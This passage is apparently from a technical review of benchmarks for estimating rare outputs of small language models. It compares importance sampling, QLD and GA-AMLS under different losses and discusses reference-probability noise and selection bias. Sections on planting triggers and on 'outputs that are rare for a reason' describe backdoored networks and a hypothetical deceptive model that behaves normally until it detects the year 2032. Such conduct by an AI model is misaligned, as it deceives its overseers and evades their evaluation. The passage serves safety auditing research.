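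Some of the published reference values also contain mistakes. The organisers calculated most of them numerically and warn of small differences. For the linear problem with ten variables and β = 5, they give 2.92 × 10⁻⁷ instead of the exact 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, a negligible difference. But for the problem with 225 variables, they list p = 6.03 × 10⁻⁵ next to β = 3.43, which implies a probability five times higher. Another entry lists p = 0.36 and β = −0.15, but integrating its performance function gives a probability of 0.56, which matches the listed β and not the listed p. Anyone who reuses such a collection should recompute the answers where a formula allows it.

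### Borrowing these tests for neural networks

Hiding the test functions is the easiest part to copy. Researchers who can see the answers may tune a method to them, even unintentionally. TNO's problems lost their protection against this when TNO published them, but someone testing estimators on neural networks can generate new networks for every round. A later contest on random networks keeps its test networks hidden to prevent such tuning.

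Repeated runs take little compute on small problems and reveal occasional severe errors. If a method misses a region on 4% of its runs, five runs have an 18% chance of including a miss and 50 runs have an 87% chance. But a benchmark also needs a wide range of targets, because errors can differ far more between targets than between runs, as they did for GA-AMLS and QLD. Engineering benchmarks typically have few problems.

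TNO's 27 problems differ from language models most in their inputs. Twelve have only two variables, and only two have more than 21. Most have smooth performance functions, so a small step changes g only slightly and earlier evaluations help predict later ones, whereas replacing one word in a string can change a language model's output completely. Normally distributed inputs also have a natural centre, which token strings lack, and failure probability is often concentrated around the few failure points nearest to it. There is also no reason to expect a language model to have only two or four failure regions, since even Bai and colleagues' small digit classifier had at least 100.

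Black-box access also excludes many of the methods of interest, because the server returns only g. QLD and GA-AMLS need the network's activations, and ITGIS needs gradients. An entrant could approximate a gradient by changing one input at a time, but with 225 variables, each gradient takes 225 extra calls, over 2% of the budget.

A neural network's output probabilities can be computed exactly if its input is short enough to enumerate. A model that reads two tokens from a vocabulary of 32,768 has 2³⁰ possible inputs. Running it on all of them would take a quarter as many model calls as Wu and Hilton's reference samples and would give the exact probability of every output token under any input distribution. Two tokens are enough to create triggers that work only in combination, where MHIS should have an advantage over ITGIS. A third token would raise the number of inputs to 3.5 × 10¹³, about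 8,000 times the number of reference samples.

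## Brute-force reference probabilities for small networks

Enumeration works for inputs of two tokens, but Wu and Hilton's inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long. Even if 25 positions allowed only ten tokens each, there would be 10²⁵ possible inputs. Wu and Hilton therefore estimate their reference probabilities by sampling instead of exhaustive counting, using 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each combination of three transformers and eight input distributions.

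Each run produces exactly one of the 48,262 tokens in the models' vocabulary, which counts as a hit for that token and a miss for all the others. Estimating the probabilities of 256 targets therefore takes no more runs than estimating one.

### The cost of 2³² runs

Parulekar and Liu report that the forward passes for one ITGIS estimate on the two-layer model take 2.30 × 10¹³ FLOPs. If that figure covers all 65,536 runs, one run takes about 3.5 × 10⁸ FLOPs, and 2³² runs take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about four hours. Divided among 256 targets, the 2³² runs take 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per target, only about twice what GA-AMLS uses for one target.

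The compute needed for a run depends mainly on the number of layers and the length of the input. A layer of width 512 has about 3.1 million weights, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so 25 tokens take about 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOPs per layer. Converting the final internal values into 48,262 logits adds 0.5 × 10⁸ FLOPs. By this arithmetic, the four-layer model needs about twice as much compute per run as the two-layer one. The references for all 24 combinations of model and input distribution took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or five days on the same processor.

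Total parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute models this small need. The four-layer model's weights, published by Nanda as *GELU_4L512W_C4_Code*, fill a 254 MB file, enough for about 63 million numbers. About 49 million of these belong to the two vocabulary tables. The model only looks up entries in the first table, and it uses the second just once per run.

In large models the layers hold most of the parameters, so the compute needed rises roughly in proportion to model size. With seven billion parameters and the same short inputs, 2³² runs would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or six months on the processor above. Prompts of 1,000 tokens would increase the time to about 19 years. A well-funded laboratory could spread the work over thousands of processors, but it would have to repeat the runs for every model and input distribution.

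### An earlier check on smaller networks

Brute-force references for neural networks predate the work on language models. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied splitting to the inputs of several networks and compared the results with naive sampling. Most were image classifiers, for which they estimated the probability that a small random change to an image alters the network's answer. The last column of the table shows the smallest probability that naive sampling can measure with a relative error of 10%.

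| Network | Random inputs per estimate | Time per estimate | Probability measured to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detector with six inputs | 10¹⁰ | 3 minutes | 10⁻⁸ |
| Image classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 × 10⁹ | 20 minutes | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Image classifier with about 2 million parameters | 5 × 10⁶ | 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The number of runs per second falls by a factor of about 40,000 from the first row to the last. The largest network's reference would barely reach the top of Wu and Hilton's range.

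The collision detector, which predicts whether two cars will collide, is small enough for a second kind of reference, formal verification, which proves whether any input violates a given property. Of 500 properties, 172 could be violated. Splitting found violations for all 172, while naive sampling found none for eight of them, even with ten billion inputs. But verification shows only that a probability is above zero, so nothing could confirm the size of splitting's estimates for those eight. When Webb and colleagues measured bias, they used only properties with probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, for which naive sampling had found at least 3,000 violations. Splitting agreed closely with naive sampling on these properties, but splitting is least needed at such probabilities.

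### How noisy the references are

The reference probabilities come from naive sampling, so their relative error is about 1/√(np), where n = 2³² is the number of samples and p is the probability being estimated. The sample covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, but this doesn't affect the error.

| True p | Expected hits in 2³² runs | Relative error | Range containing the recorded value about 95% of the time |
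|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% | 0.2 to 2.1 times p |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% | 0.7 to 1.3 times p |
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% | 0.91 to 1.09 times p |
| 10⁻⁵ | 42,950 | 0.5% | 0.99 to 1.01 times p |

A benchmark user knows the number of hits but not the true probability p. A token with five hits has a recorded probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, a sevenfold range. For a token with no hits, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

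Many targets have so few hits that their reference probabilities are noisy. Parulekar and Liu's counts for the three models add up to 1,310 targets with between five and 19 hits, out of 5,926 (22%). Reducing the relative error to 10% at p = 10⁻⁹ would take 10¹¹ runs, 23 times as many as Wu and Hilton used.

Current methods make errors much larger than the noise in the reference probabilities. At five hits, that noise has a standard deviation of about 0.19 orders of magnitude, while the errors of GA-AMLS and QLD have a standard deviation across targets of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and inputs. Even with the noisiest references and the smallest of those spreads, the noise accounts for only about a tenth of the variance. It is also nearly independent between tokens, so it partly cancels in an average over many targets.

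### Tokens that qualify by luck

Requiring each target to have at least five hits introduces a bias that averaging over many targets doesn't remove. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ gets 2.1 hits on average. Because the number of hits follows a Poisson distribution, the token has a 6.7% chance of getting five or more, in which case its recorded probability is at least 2.3 times too high.

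| True p | Expected hits | Chance of qualifying | Average recorded value if it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9 | 0.2% | 6.0 times p |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1 | 7% | 2.5 times p |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 43% | 1.45 times p |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.6 | 93% | 1.05 times p |

The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many tokens lie just below the limit. If true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, both above and below the limit, the ratio of recorded to true probability averages about 1.13 among targets with five to 19 hits and about 1.03 over the full range up to 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton's targets are slightly rarer than this, with 22% in the group with five to 19 hits, compared with 16% under an even spread. The real ratios are therefore probably slightly higher, but the bias is still small compared with the errors of current methods.

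A benchmark designer can remove this bias without extra runs by choosing the targets with one half of the sample and scoring them with the other half. This adds noise, raising the relative error at a probability of 10⁻⁹ from 48% to 68%. Some targets will also have no hits in the second half, which makes their Itakura–Saito loss infinite. But the infinite term, −ln r for a reference probability r, is the same for every estimator, so the designer can drop it when comparing them.

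### Enumerating every input

Exact references avoid both problems. Wu and Hilton's vocabulary has 48,262 tokens, which gives 48,262², or 2.33 billion, two-token inputs, little more than half of 2³². Short inputs also need less computation per run, so running the two-layer model on every pair would take roughly a tenth of the computation used for one of the sampled references. The outputs would fit in about 5 GB.

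Enumeration also lists every input that triggers each target, so a researcher could use an importance sampler's weights to check whether it undersamples any group of these inputs, even at p = 10⁻⁹.

Very short inputs are an unusual test, however. If all pairs are equally likely, each has a probability of 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the rarest targets in the range have just three triggering inputs each. A method could be good at finding three pairs among 2.33 billion but bad at estimating the combined effect of 25 varying tokens, or the reverse.

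A test can use longer inputs if it allows fewer tokens at each position. Eight positions with 16 possible tokens each give 2³² inputs, as do 32 positions with two possible tokens each. The remaining positions can hold a fixed prompt. Testing every input would take as many runs as one of Wu and Hilton's reference probabilities and would leave no sampling noise, but it would cover a narrower set of inputs.

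### Counting without enumeration

For some simple networks, a computer can count the triggering inputs without running the network on each one. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, did this for binarised networks, whose weights and internal values are all +1 or −1. They translate the network and the property of interest into a logical formula whose solutions correspond one-to-one to the triggering inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, p is the number of solutions divided by the number of possible inputs.

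Baluta and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. No known algorithm does that efficiently in general, so they use an approximate counter. It adds random conditions on the input, each of which about half of the solutions satisfy, until few enough solutions remain for a solver to list them all. It then doubles the count for each condition added. For example, if 40 solutions remain after 30 conditions, the estimate is 40 × 2³⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁰. With 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is far too small to measure by random sampling.

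At the default settings, the counter's answer is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with a probability of at least 80%. This guarantee is looser than it sounds, since a sample of 2³² runs is within the same factor 73% of the time at p = 10⁻⁹ and 91% of the time at p = 2 × 10⁻⁹. In practice the counter seems to be more accurate than its guarantee. When Baluta and colleagues tightened the factor from 1.8 to 1.1 on three formulas, the answers changed by at most about 10%, though the computation took around 16 times as long. The counter's main advantage over sampling is that its guarantee is the same however rare the event is.

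The method solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each, and the running time depended little on the proportion of inputs that satisfied the property. But the largest of the 84 networks had only 51,410 parameters, and 27 of the 31 failures involved the deepest design. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) is a more recent example of research on these networks. The four-layer transformer has over a thousand times as many parameters as the largest of the 84, and each parameter can take many more than two values.

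Two other features limit the method as a source of reference probabilities. It treats all inputs as equally likely, and Baluta and colleagues leave other distributions to future work. The internal values of a binarised network jump between −1 and +1, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and ITGIS would need a substitute for it.

### Planting a trigger

A designer can also start from the probability and build a network to match. Suppose the network should output the target whenever three particular tokens appear in three particular positions, and each has an independent chance of one in 1,000. The trigger then appears with probability t = 10⁻⁹, and the target's probability is

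p = t·h + (1 − t)·f

where h is the chance that the network outputs the target when the trigger is present, and f is the chance that it does so otherwise. If the trigger works perfectly and nothing else produces the target, then h = 1, f = 0 and p = t.

Training doesn't guarantee that a trigger will always work. Baluta and colleagues examined networks that an attacker had trained to give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern appeared in an image. In one network, the pattern worked on 77.7% of the test images that contained it but on only 0.19% of all possible images that contained it. Most possible images look like random noise, not like the handwritten digits in the test set. The designer therefore has to measure h on the benchmark's own input distribution, which is easy to do by putting the trigger into every input and counting how often it works.

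Measuring f is the hard part. Even if 2³² inputs without the trigger never produced the target, f could still be as high as 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would raise p from 10⁻⁹ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. For a trigger with t = 10⁻⁷, the same uncertainty in f changes p by less than 1%, but an ordinary reference sample is already accurate to within about 5% at that probability. Planting is most useful for rarer targets, where the designer has to build the network so that only the trigger can produce the target. One way is to reserve an output token, fix its logit at a very low value, and add a hand-built component that raises the logit only when the trigger is present.

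The planted mechanism also determines which methods can succeed. Importance sampling should do well if each of the three tokens raises the target's logit by itself, and badly if they have no effect until all three are present. A component that outputs the target when a 30-bit hash of the input equals a chosen value would give p ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and make guided search useless. Wu and Hilton use this kind of case to argue for methods that don't need to find a triggering input. A benchmark of planted triggers would therefore need several kinds of mechanism, and its designer would have to guess which resemble the causes of rare outputs in ordinary trained models.

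## Which inputs and which outputs the tests use

Wu and Hilton avoided that guess by feeding random text to ordinary trained models, with nothing planted in them, and taking their targets from the rare outputs that appeared. Their results therefore depend on which kinds of random text and which target outputs they chose.

### Eight kinds of random text

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions. Each fixes the input length and gives every position its own list of possible tokens and their probabilities. The table follows the fuller descriptions in Wu's 2025 thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, which covers the same experiments.

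| Name | Tokens | What the input contains |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Digits and letters from a to f, as in a random hexadecimal string |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised words and word pieces, as common as in Python code |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, always ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, always starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed" or "She screamed", then capital letters and punctuation |
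| english | 26 | English words and punctuation, as common as in English text |
| spanish | 25 | Words and word pieces, as common as in Spanish text |
| icl | 29 | A repeating pattern of letters and words that begin with them |

One of the caps inputs begins *He screamed: "ESOTTULEBOV.,WR!!* and one of the english inputs includes the words *invent School not found from cm an in one*. The last distribution is named after in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. A sample begins *A for American R for Return C for crack* and continues until the single letters spell ARCTHEORY. It ends with a random letter and the word "for", and the model supplies the next word. Of the 29 tokens, only the nine example words and the final letter vary between samples.

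The tokens in each input are independent, so the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the english inputs, for example, "not" is no more likely to precede "found" than to precede any other equally common word.

Drawing the input tokens independently helps the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS. ITGIS also draws each token independently, so the weight of a hit is a product of one ratio per position. MHIS changes one token at a time, and the probabilities of the unchanged tokens cancel out when it decides whether to accept the change. ARC describes independence as necessary to define ITGIS and very convenient for MHIS. QLD, GLD and GA-AMLS never use the probability of an input, so independence doesn't help them.

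### How the targets were drawn

Wu and Hilton randomly drew up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ for each model and input distribution. Only the hex inputs had fewer than 256 eligible tokens, with 159 on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, and Wu and Hilton used all of these. They drew targets separately for each model, so a comparison between model sizes also compares different targets.

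The targets are more densely packed at lower probabilities. Going by Parulekar and Liu's counts, there are about 1,200 targets per factor of ten in probability above 5 × 10⁻⁷ and about 2,100 below 5 × 10⁻⁹. Between these ranges, the density rises steadily as the probability falls, which suggests that many more tokens lie just below 10⁻⁹, where the benchmark has no targets.

### Development and test inputs

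Wu and Hilton developed their methods on only the first four distributions in the table, to limit overfitting. They finalised the methods before trying the other four, and found qualitatively the same results on both halves. The split is reasonably demanding, since the first four consist of code or code-like strings and the others mostly of ordinary words. But the tokens are independent in all eight, so the split can't test how well a method would do on connected text.

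Parulekar and Liu kept the same split for GA-AMLS. By then the older methods' results on all eight distributions had been public for over a year, so anyone designing a rival to QLD could already see where QLD did badly. This makes the second half a slightly weaker test.

The main settings of GA-AMLS were tuned on 100 random tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, not on the benchmark's targets. The best settings for these tokens may not be the best for rarer ones, just as a correction fitted to common outputs may not suit rare ones.

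One of these settings is how heavy the tails of the fitted activation distribution are. Tuning correctly selected heavy tails over a normal distribution. Parulekar and Liu later varied the setting in the two-layer model, using 12 rare targets for each of three input distributions. On hex, the chosen setting gave one estimate that was at least a thousand times too low. Heavier tails gave none, lighter tails gave six, and a normal distribution gave 11. With only 12 targets, the difference between none and one means little, but that between one and 11 is clear. The setting mattered much less on the colon and english inputs, so a benchmark without hex might not have revealed the problem.

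### How much the inputs change the scores

On the four-layer model, MHIS has an Itakura–Saito loss of 0.55 on the icl inputs and 2.19 on the spanish inputs, while ITGIS has losses of 2.30 and 1.66. MHIS would therefore look far better than ITGIS on a benchmark made only of icl inputs, but worse on one made only of spanish inputs. A plausible reason is that the icl pattern depends on how letters and words go together, which MHIS can exploit but ITGIS can't.

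Which estimator does best on the icl inputs also depends on the model. Parulekar and Liu score the estimators using SPB loss at α = 1.5, which treats overestimates and underestimates about equally. ITGIS does best on the one- and two-layer models, but on the four-layer model MHIS's loss is about 24 times lower than ITGIS's.

The choice of inputs matters just as much when comparing GA-AMLS with QLD. The next table gives their losses on the two-layer model, again at α = 1.5. The last two rows are recalculated from the scores for the separate distributions.

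| Inputs | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 66.2 | 272.6 |
| camel | 93.0 | 27.8 |
| colon | 48.0 | 12.6 |
| if | 48.4 | 7.3 |
| caps | 56.8 | 20.6 |
| english | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| spanish | 61.2 | 15.0 |
| icl | 38.1 | 28.9 |
| Average of the eight distributions | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| Average without hex | 51.9 | 19.1 |
| Average over all 1,951 targets | 53.0 | 39.8 |

Parulekar and Liu call the result on this model a tie, and the average loss over the eight distributions supports that. But GA-AMLS has the lower loss on six of them, and without hex its average loss is less than half of QLD's. The tie also depends on giving each distribution equal weight. Hex has 159 targets and every other distribution has 256, so each hex target counts 1.6 times as much as any other target. If every target counts equally, GA-AMLS is clearly ahead.

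The scores for each distribution are more useful than these averages. None of the averages is the correct one, because there is no reason to think that one-eighth of an auditor's inputs will be hexadecimal. The separate scores suggest that GA-AMLS is usually more accurate under this loss but can fail badly on some kinds of input.

### Tokens that never appeared

An auditor chooses a target output because it would be harmful, without knowing whether its probability is above 10⁻⁹. The benchmark tests only tokens that appeared at least five times in the reference run, so it doesn't show what estimate a method would produce for an output that is far rarer, or impossible.

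The reference run allows a partial test on tokens that never appeared. A token with a true probability of 10⁻⁸ has a chance of only e^(−43), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, of never appearing in 2³² runs, so an estimate of 10⁻⁸ or more for a token that never appeared is almost certainly too high. Counting these overestimates would need no further reference runs, and it would be particularly informative for QLD, which is biased upward.

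### Outputs that are rare for a reason

Most of the benchmark's targets are probably rare because several weak influences have to coincide before the model outputs the token. A dangerous output could instead be rare because it depends on a specific condition, as in Hilton's example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A random draw from the vocabulary is unlikely to include many outputs of this kind, and a method that does well on the others may miss them. If the mechanism leaves no trace until the condition is met, gradients won't lead a search towards it and activations from ordinary inputs won't reveal it.

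The input distribution also has to make the condition possible. The english inputs contain only letters and punctuation, so they can never include the digits 2032. If the failure occurs only when the year is written in digits, its probability under this distribution is exactly zero, and an estimate of zero would be correct but falsely reassuring. The digits 2032 appear in about one in 1,800 random strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, though a model may not process them as a year there.

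### Connected text

ARC itself calls independent tokens "a pretty restrictive choice". Suppose a four-word phrase triggers a failure, and each of its words accounts for one in 1,000 words of English. With independent words, the phrase begins at a given position with probability 10⁻¹². In real text, a stock phrase might begin at one position in 100,000, which is ten million times as often. A perfect estimate for independent words would then be almost useless for judging the risk in real use.

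ARC suggests using a separate generative model to produce the inputs. QLD and GLD could then run unchanged, because they need only samples. MHIS would need extra computation, since changing one token changes the probabilities of all later tokens. ITGIS would be harder to adapt because, if it still drew tokens independently, most of its samples would be incoherent strings that the model would almost never generate, and the rare coherent ones would have enormous importance weights.

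Reference probabilities would also take more compute. If the generator were the size of the two-layer model, producing and testing each input would take roughly five times as much compute as testing alone, mostly because the generator has to score the whole vocabulary for every token it writes. A first step that needs less compute would be to let each token depend only on the one before it, using a table of word pairs. The inputs would still not be real prose, but common two-word phrases would appear at realistic rates. MHIS would also remain easy to run, because changing a token would affect only two factors in the input's probability.

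### Harmful behaviour and longer outputs

ARC's other main reservation is that single-token targets are unrealistic. If one token were dangerous, a developer could block it with a filter. ARC worries about behaviours that involve long stretches of generated text or actions in the outside world. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* comes closer to this by taking any harmful reply to a given query as its target. Parulekar and Liu likewise present safety applications as a motivation for their work, not as a result of their experiments.

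A modest step in this direction would be to use groups of tokens as targets, such as all the insults in the vocabulary. The model outputs only one token per run, so a group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, which can be estimated from the existing reference run. The reference would also be more precise for a group than for its individual tokens. For example, the references for a hundred tokens with probabilities of 10⁻⁹ each are unreliable, but the run measures their total probability of 10⁻⁷ to within about 5%. If the designer chose the group by its meaning before looking at the counts, the reference would also avoid the selection bias that affects single tokens near 10⁻⁹.

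Testing on groups of tokens would measure a different skill, however. If one token in a group has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the 99 others have 10⁻⁸ each, the most likely token contributes 91% of the total. A method could be wrong about all the others and still do well, so a benchmark would need to test single tokens too.

The tests could also use short output sequences. Suppose the model outputs a certain first token on one in 1,000 inputs, and follows it with a certain second token on one in 1,000 of those. Among 2³² inputs, about 4.3 million would produce the first token, and only those would need a second step. About 4,300 would produce the pair, enough to measure its probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 1.5%. Adapting the estimators to sequences would take more work than adapting the reference measurement. QLD, for example, models the activation that determines the next token, but the second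 token depends on another activation, which the model computes only after choosing the first token.

### A better set of targets

A better benchmark would include single tokens, groups of tokens and short sequences, as well as tokens that never appeared in the reference run and some targets with a known switch. It would also draw similar numbers of targets from each factor of ten in probability, so that the average didn't depend on how many tokens fall in each part of the range. Each new round would need input distributions that no method's designers had seen, including some with connected text.

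Knowing why each target is rare would also help. For the more common targets, a designer could save the inputs that produced them in the reference run and check whether most share a particular token, share a combination of tokens, or have nothing obvious in common. Separate scores for these three cases would be more useful to an auditor than an average over random tokens, because they would show which kinds of failure each method tends to miss. The rarest targets have too few hits for this, so the designer would need enumerable inputs or planted triggers.

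## Comparisons of estimators on small transformers

Two papers rank estimators on this benchmark, and their rankings conflict. Wu and Hilton (ICLR 2025) ranked importance sampling first, while Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) ranked it last. Both used the same three models, eight input distributions and reference probabilities, but they scored the estimates differently. Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with the affine fit before computing the loss, while Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with SPB loss, which stays finite when an estimate is zero. Yang and colleagues mention a third paper in this setting, by Cao and colleagues, which improves computational efficiency.

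### Fitted estimates

The table gives the average Itakura–Saito losses that Wu and Hilton measured after the fit. The percentages show how much lower each method's loss is than the best constant's.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 (5%) | 2.50 (3%) | 2.48 (5%) |
| QLD | 1.70 (32%) | 2.09 (19%) | 2.16 (18%) |
| ITGIS | 1.37 (45%) | 1.70 (34%) | 1.92 (27%) |
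| MHIS | 1.55 (38%) | 1.65 (36%) | 1.48 (44%) |

GLD barely beats a constant guess. QLD clearly beats a constant but does worse than both importance sampling methods at every model size. Ranking the estimators by squared log error gave broadly the same order, so the ranking doesn't depend on the heavier penalty that Itakura–Saito loss puts on underestimates.

ITGIS performs best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model. ARC suggests that larger models are harder to approximate with a linear function and depend more on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS does not account for. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

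The result is more credible because it went against the method that ARC hoped would win. Hilton told his audience that black-box methods, meaning those that search for inputs, were currently ahead. In the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, someone who refers to ARC's research programme as "our agenda" calls the paper a negative result for it, though not a conclusive one. The result may even understate the lead of importance sampling. ARC says that ITGIS and MHIS might have been beaten by more advanced samplers that it didn't implement, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer partly built samples towards the target.

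### Raw estimates

Parulekar and Liu added GA-AMLS and left out GLD and the fit. The first four rows of the next table are their averages. SPB loss at α = 1.5 penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally. At α = 2, it is Itakura–Saito loss with a cap on the penalty for an estimate of zero.

| Method | α = 1.5, one layer | Two layers | Four layers | α = 2, one layer | Two layers | Four layers |
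|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| Constant | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Always zero | 570 | 610 | 610 | 2.4 million | 2.6 million | 2.7 million |

GA-AMLS has the lowest loss of the four methods at α = 1.5, though by a small margin on the two-layer model, and QLD has the lowest at α = 2. This reversal appears on most combinations of model and input distribution. GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD on 20 of the 24 combinations at α = 1.5, while QLD has the lower loss on all 24 at α = 2.

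However, just a few estimates can decide the comparison at α = 2. On english inputs with the one-layer model, GA-AMLS has an average loss of 1,184, or 303,000 in total over 256 targets. A single estimate of zero for a target at 10⁻⁷ produces a loss of the same size. QLD also leads where GA-AMLS makes no such error, but by much less. On colon inputs with the same model, QLD has a loss of 5.3 and GA-AMLS has a loss of 11.4.

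The last two rows are not in Parulekar and Liu's tables. At α = 1.5, the constant is 10⁻⁷, and the values in both rows rest on the assumption that targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each of the five ranges of hit counts that Parulekar and Liu report. At α = 2, the constant's losses are Wu and Hilton's measurements of Itakura–Saito loss.

No method beats the constant on average, at either α or any model size. At α = 1.5, the constant of 10⁻⁷ is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, so its loss on any single target is at most 16.2. The best average any method achieves at that α is higher, at 17.3 for GA-AMLS on the one-layer model. The constant has an advantage because choosing it relies on knowing that every target lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Even so, the comparison shows that the raw averages of both methods are poor.

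An average can be poor even when most estimates are reasonable. Parulekar and Liu's plots show GA-AMLS estimates centred close to the true values. In their repeated-run study, the standard deviation of the errors across targets was 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude for GA-AMLS and 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD, depending on the model and inputs. The best constant is typically off by about 1.1 orders of magnitude, which is inside both ranges, so GA-AMLS is probably more accurate than a constant on its better inputs and much less accurate on hex.

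### Why importance sampling fell to last place

At α = 2, collapsed estimates account for essentially all of the loss. Overestimates add little, since even an estimate of 1 for a target of 10⁻⁹ has a loss of only about 20. MHIS's average loss on the one-layer model is 312,000. Overestimates contribute at most about 20 of this, so the rest must come from estimates that are too low, many of them at or near zero.

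The loss at α = 1.5 is harder to explain. A zero costs about p/ε at α = 2, where ε is 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, and slightly less than 2√(p/ε) at α = 1.5, where ε is 3.5 × 10⁻¹². Suppose a method's average loss at α = 2 is L, and zeros account for all of it. Because an average of square roots can't exceed the square root of the average, those zeros can add at most

2√(L × 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ / 3.5 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.61√L

to the average at α = 1.5.

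| Method and model | Most that zeros can add at α = 1.5 | Measured loss at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS, one layer | 178 | 225 |
| ITGIS, two layers | 357 | 443 |
| ITGIS, four layers | 450 | 707 |
| MHIS, one layer | 343 | 456 |
| MHIS, two layers | 328 | 453 |
| MHIS, four layers | 324 | 380 |

Estimates of zero can't account for the whole loss in any of the six cases. At least 15% to 36% of the loss, depending on the case, comes from estimates that are well above zero but still badly wrong. The true share is probably larger, because zeros produce their maximum loss only if every estimate is zero and every target has the same probability. Overestimating or underestimating by a factor of 10,000 gives a loss of 196 at α = 1.5, so it would take many errors of that size to account for the rest. Parulekar and Liu emphasise the collapse to zero, which is the right explanation at α = 2 but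 incomplete at α = 1.5.

Some of the remaining errors are probably overestimates. On the four-layer model, an estimator that always output zero would score about 610 at α = 1.5, and ITGIS scores 656 if every target counts equally. An underestimate never adds more to the score than an estimate of zero would for the same target, so a score above 610 requires some estimates that are far too high. However, the margin is small enough that an uneven spread of targets could also produce it.

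After fitting, the ITGIS estimates on the four-layer model have 27% lower loss than the constant. They therefore contain information about which targets are more probable, even though the raw estimates are about as bad as estimating zero for every target.

The settings of the importance samplers may also have contributed. Both methods have a temperature that controls how strongly they favour inputs with a high target score. Parulekar and Liu reused the temperatures that Wu and Hilton had tuned for experiments in which a fit replaces zeros and corrects constant factors. Temperatures chosen to suit the raw estimates might lead to fewer severe errors. GA-AMLS did not have this disadvantage, because Parulekar and Liu tuned it themselves and never intended to fit its output.

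### QLD's overestimates and its corrected code

QLD's typical estimate on colon inputs to the one-layer model is hundreds of times too high, which raises its loss much more at α = 1.5 than at α = 2. The measured losses are 58 at α = 1.5 and 5.3 at α = 2. If every estimate were too low by the same factor, a loss of 58 at α = 1.5 would require a factor of about 960, and the loss at α = 2 would then be about 950, far above the measured 5.3. If every estimate were instead about 550 times too high, the loss would be 5.3 at α = 2 and 43 at α = 1.5, and some variation around that factor would account for the rest of the 58.

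The overestimates are worst for the rarest targets. Among those with 5 to 19 hits in the reference run, QLD's average loss at α = 1.5 is 139, 108 and 95 for the three model sizes. An estimate of zero has a loss of at most 69 for any target in this group, so estimating zero for all of them would score better than QLD, even though a safety auditor should want that estimate least.

Removing the fit hurts QLD as well as the importance samplers. On the one-layer model, QLD's loss is 1.70 with the fit and 7.9 at α = 2 without it. QLD overtakes the importance samplers because their losses rise far more. At α = 1.5 it does so despite its bias, while at α = 2 the bias helps it avoid the errors that the loss penalizes most.

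The two papers also report results from different versions of QLD. QLD splits activations along a direction found by searching for the shortest activation vector that produces the target. That vector lies on the boundary of the region that produces the target, and the public code wrongly rejected points just inside the boundary. Wu and Hilton mention a tolerance bug in a footnote and judge it harmless. Parulekar and Liu report that correcting the code improves QLD, but they don't give side-by-side figures for the two versions.

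The correction can't explain the fall of the importance samplers, because it didn't change their code and their raw losses are also far above a constant's. It might explain part of QLD's rise. To rank first with the fit, the corrected QLD would have to lower its loss on the four-layer model from 2.16 to below 1.48, removing 44% of the constant's loss instead of 18%. That would be a large gain from a tolerance setting, but nobody has published the corrected loss.

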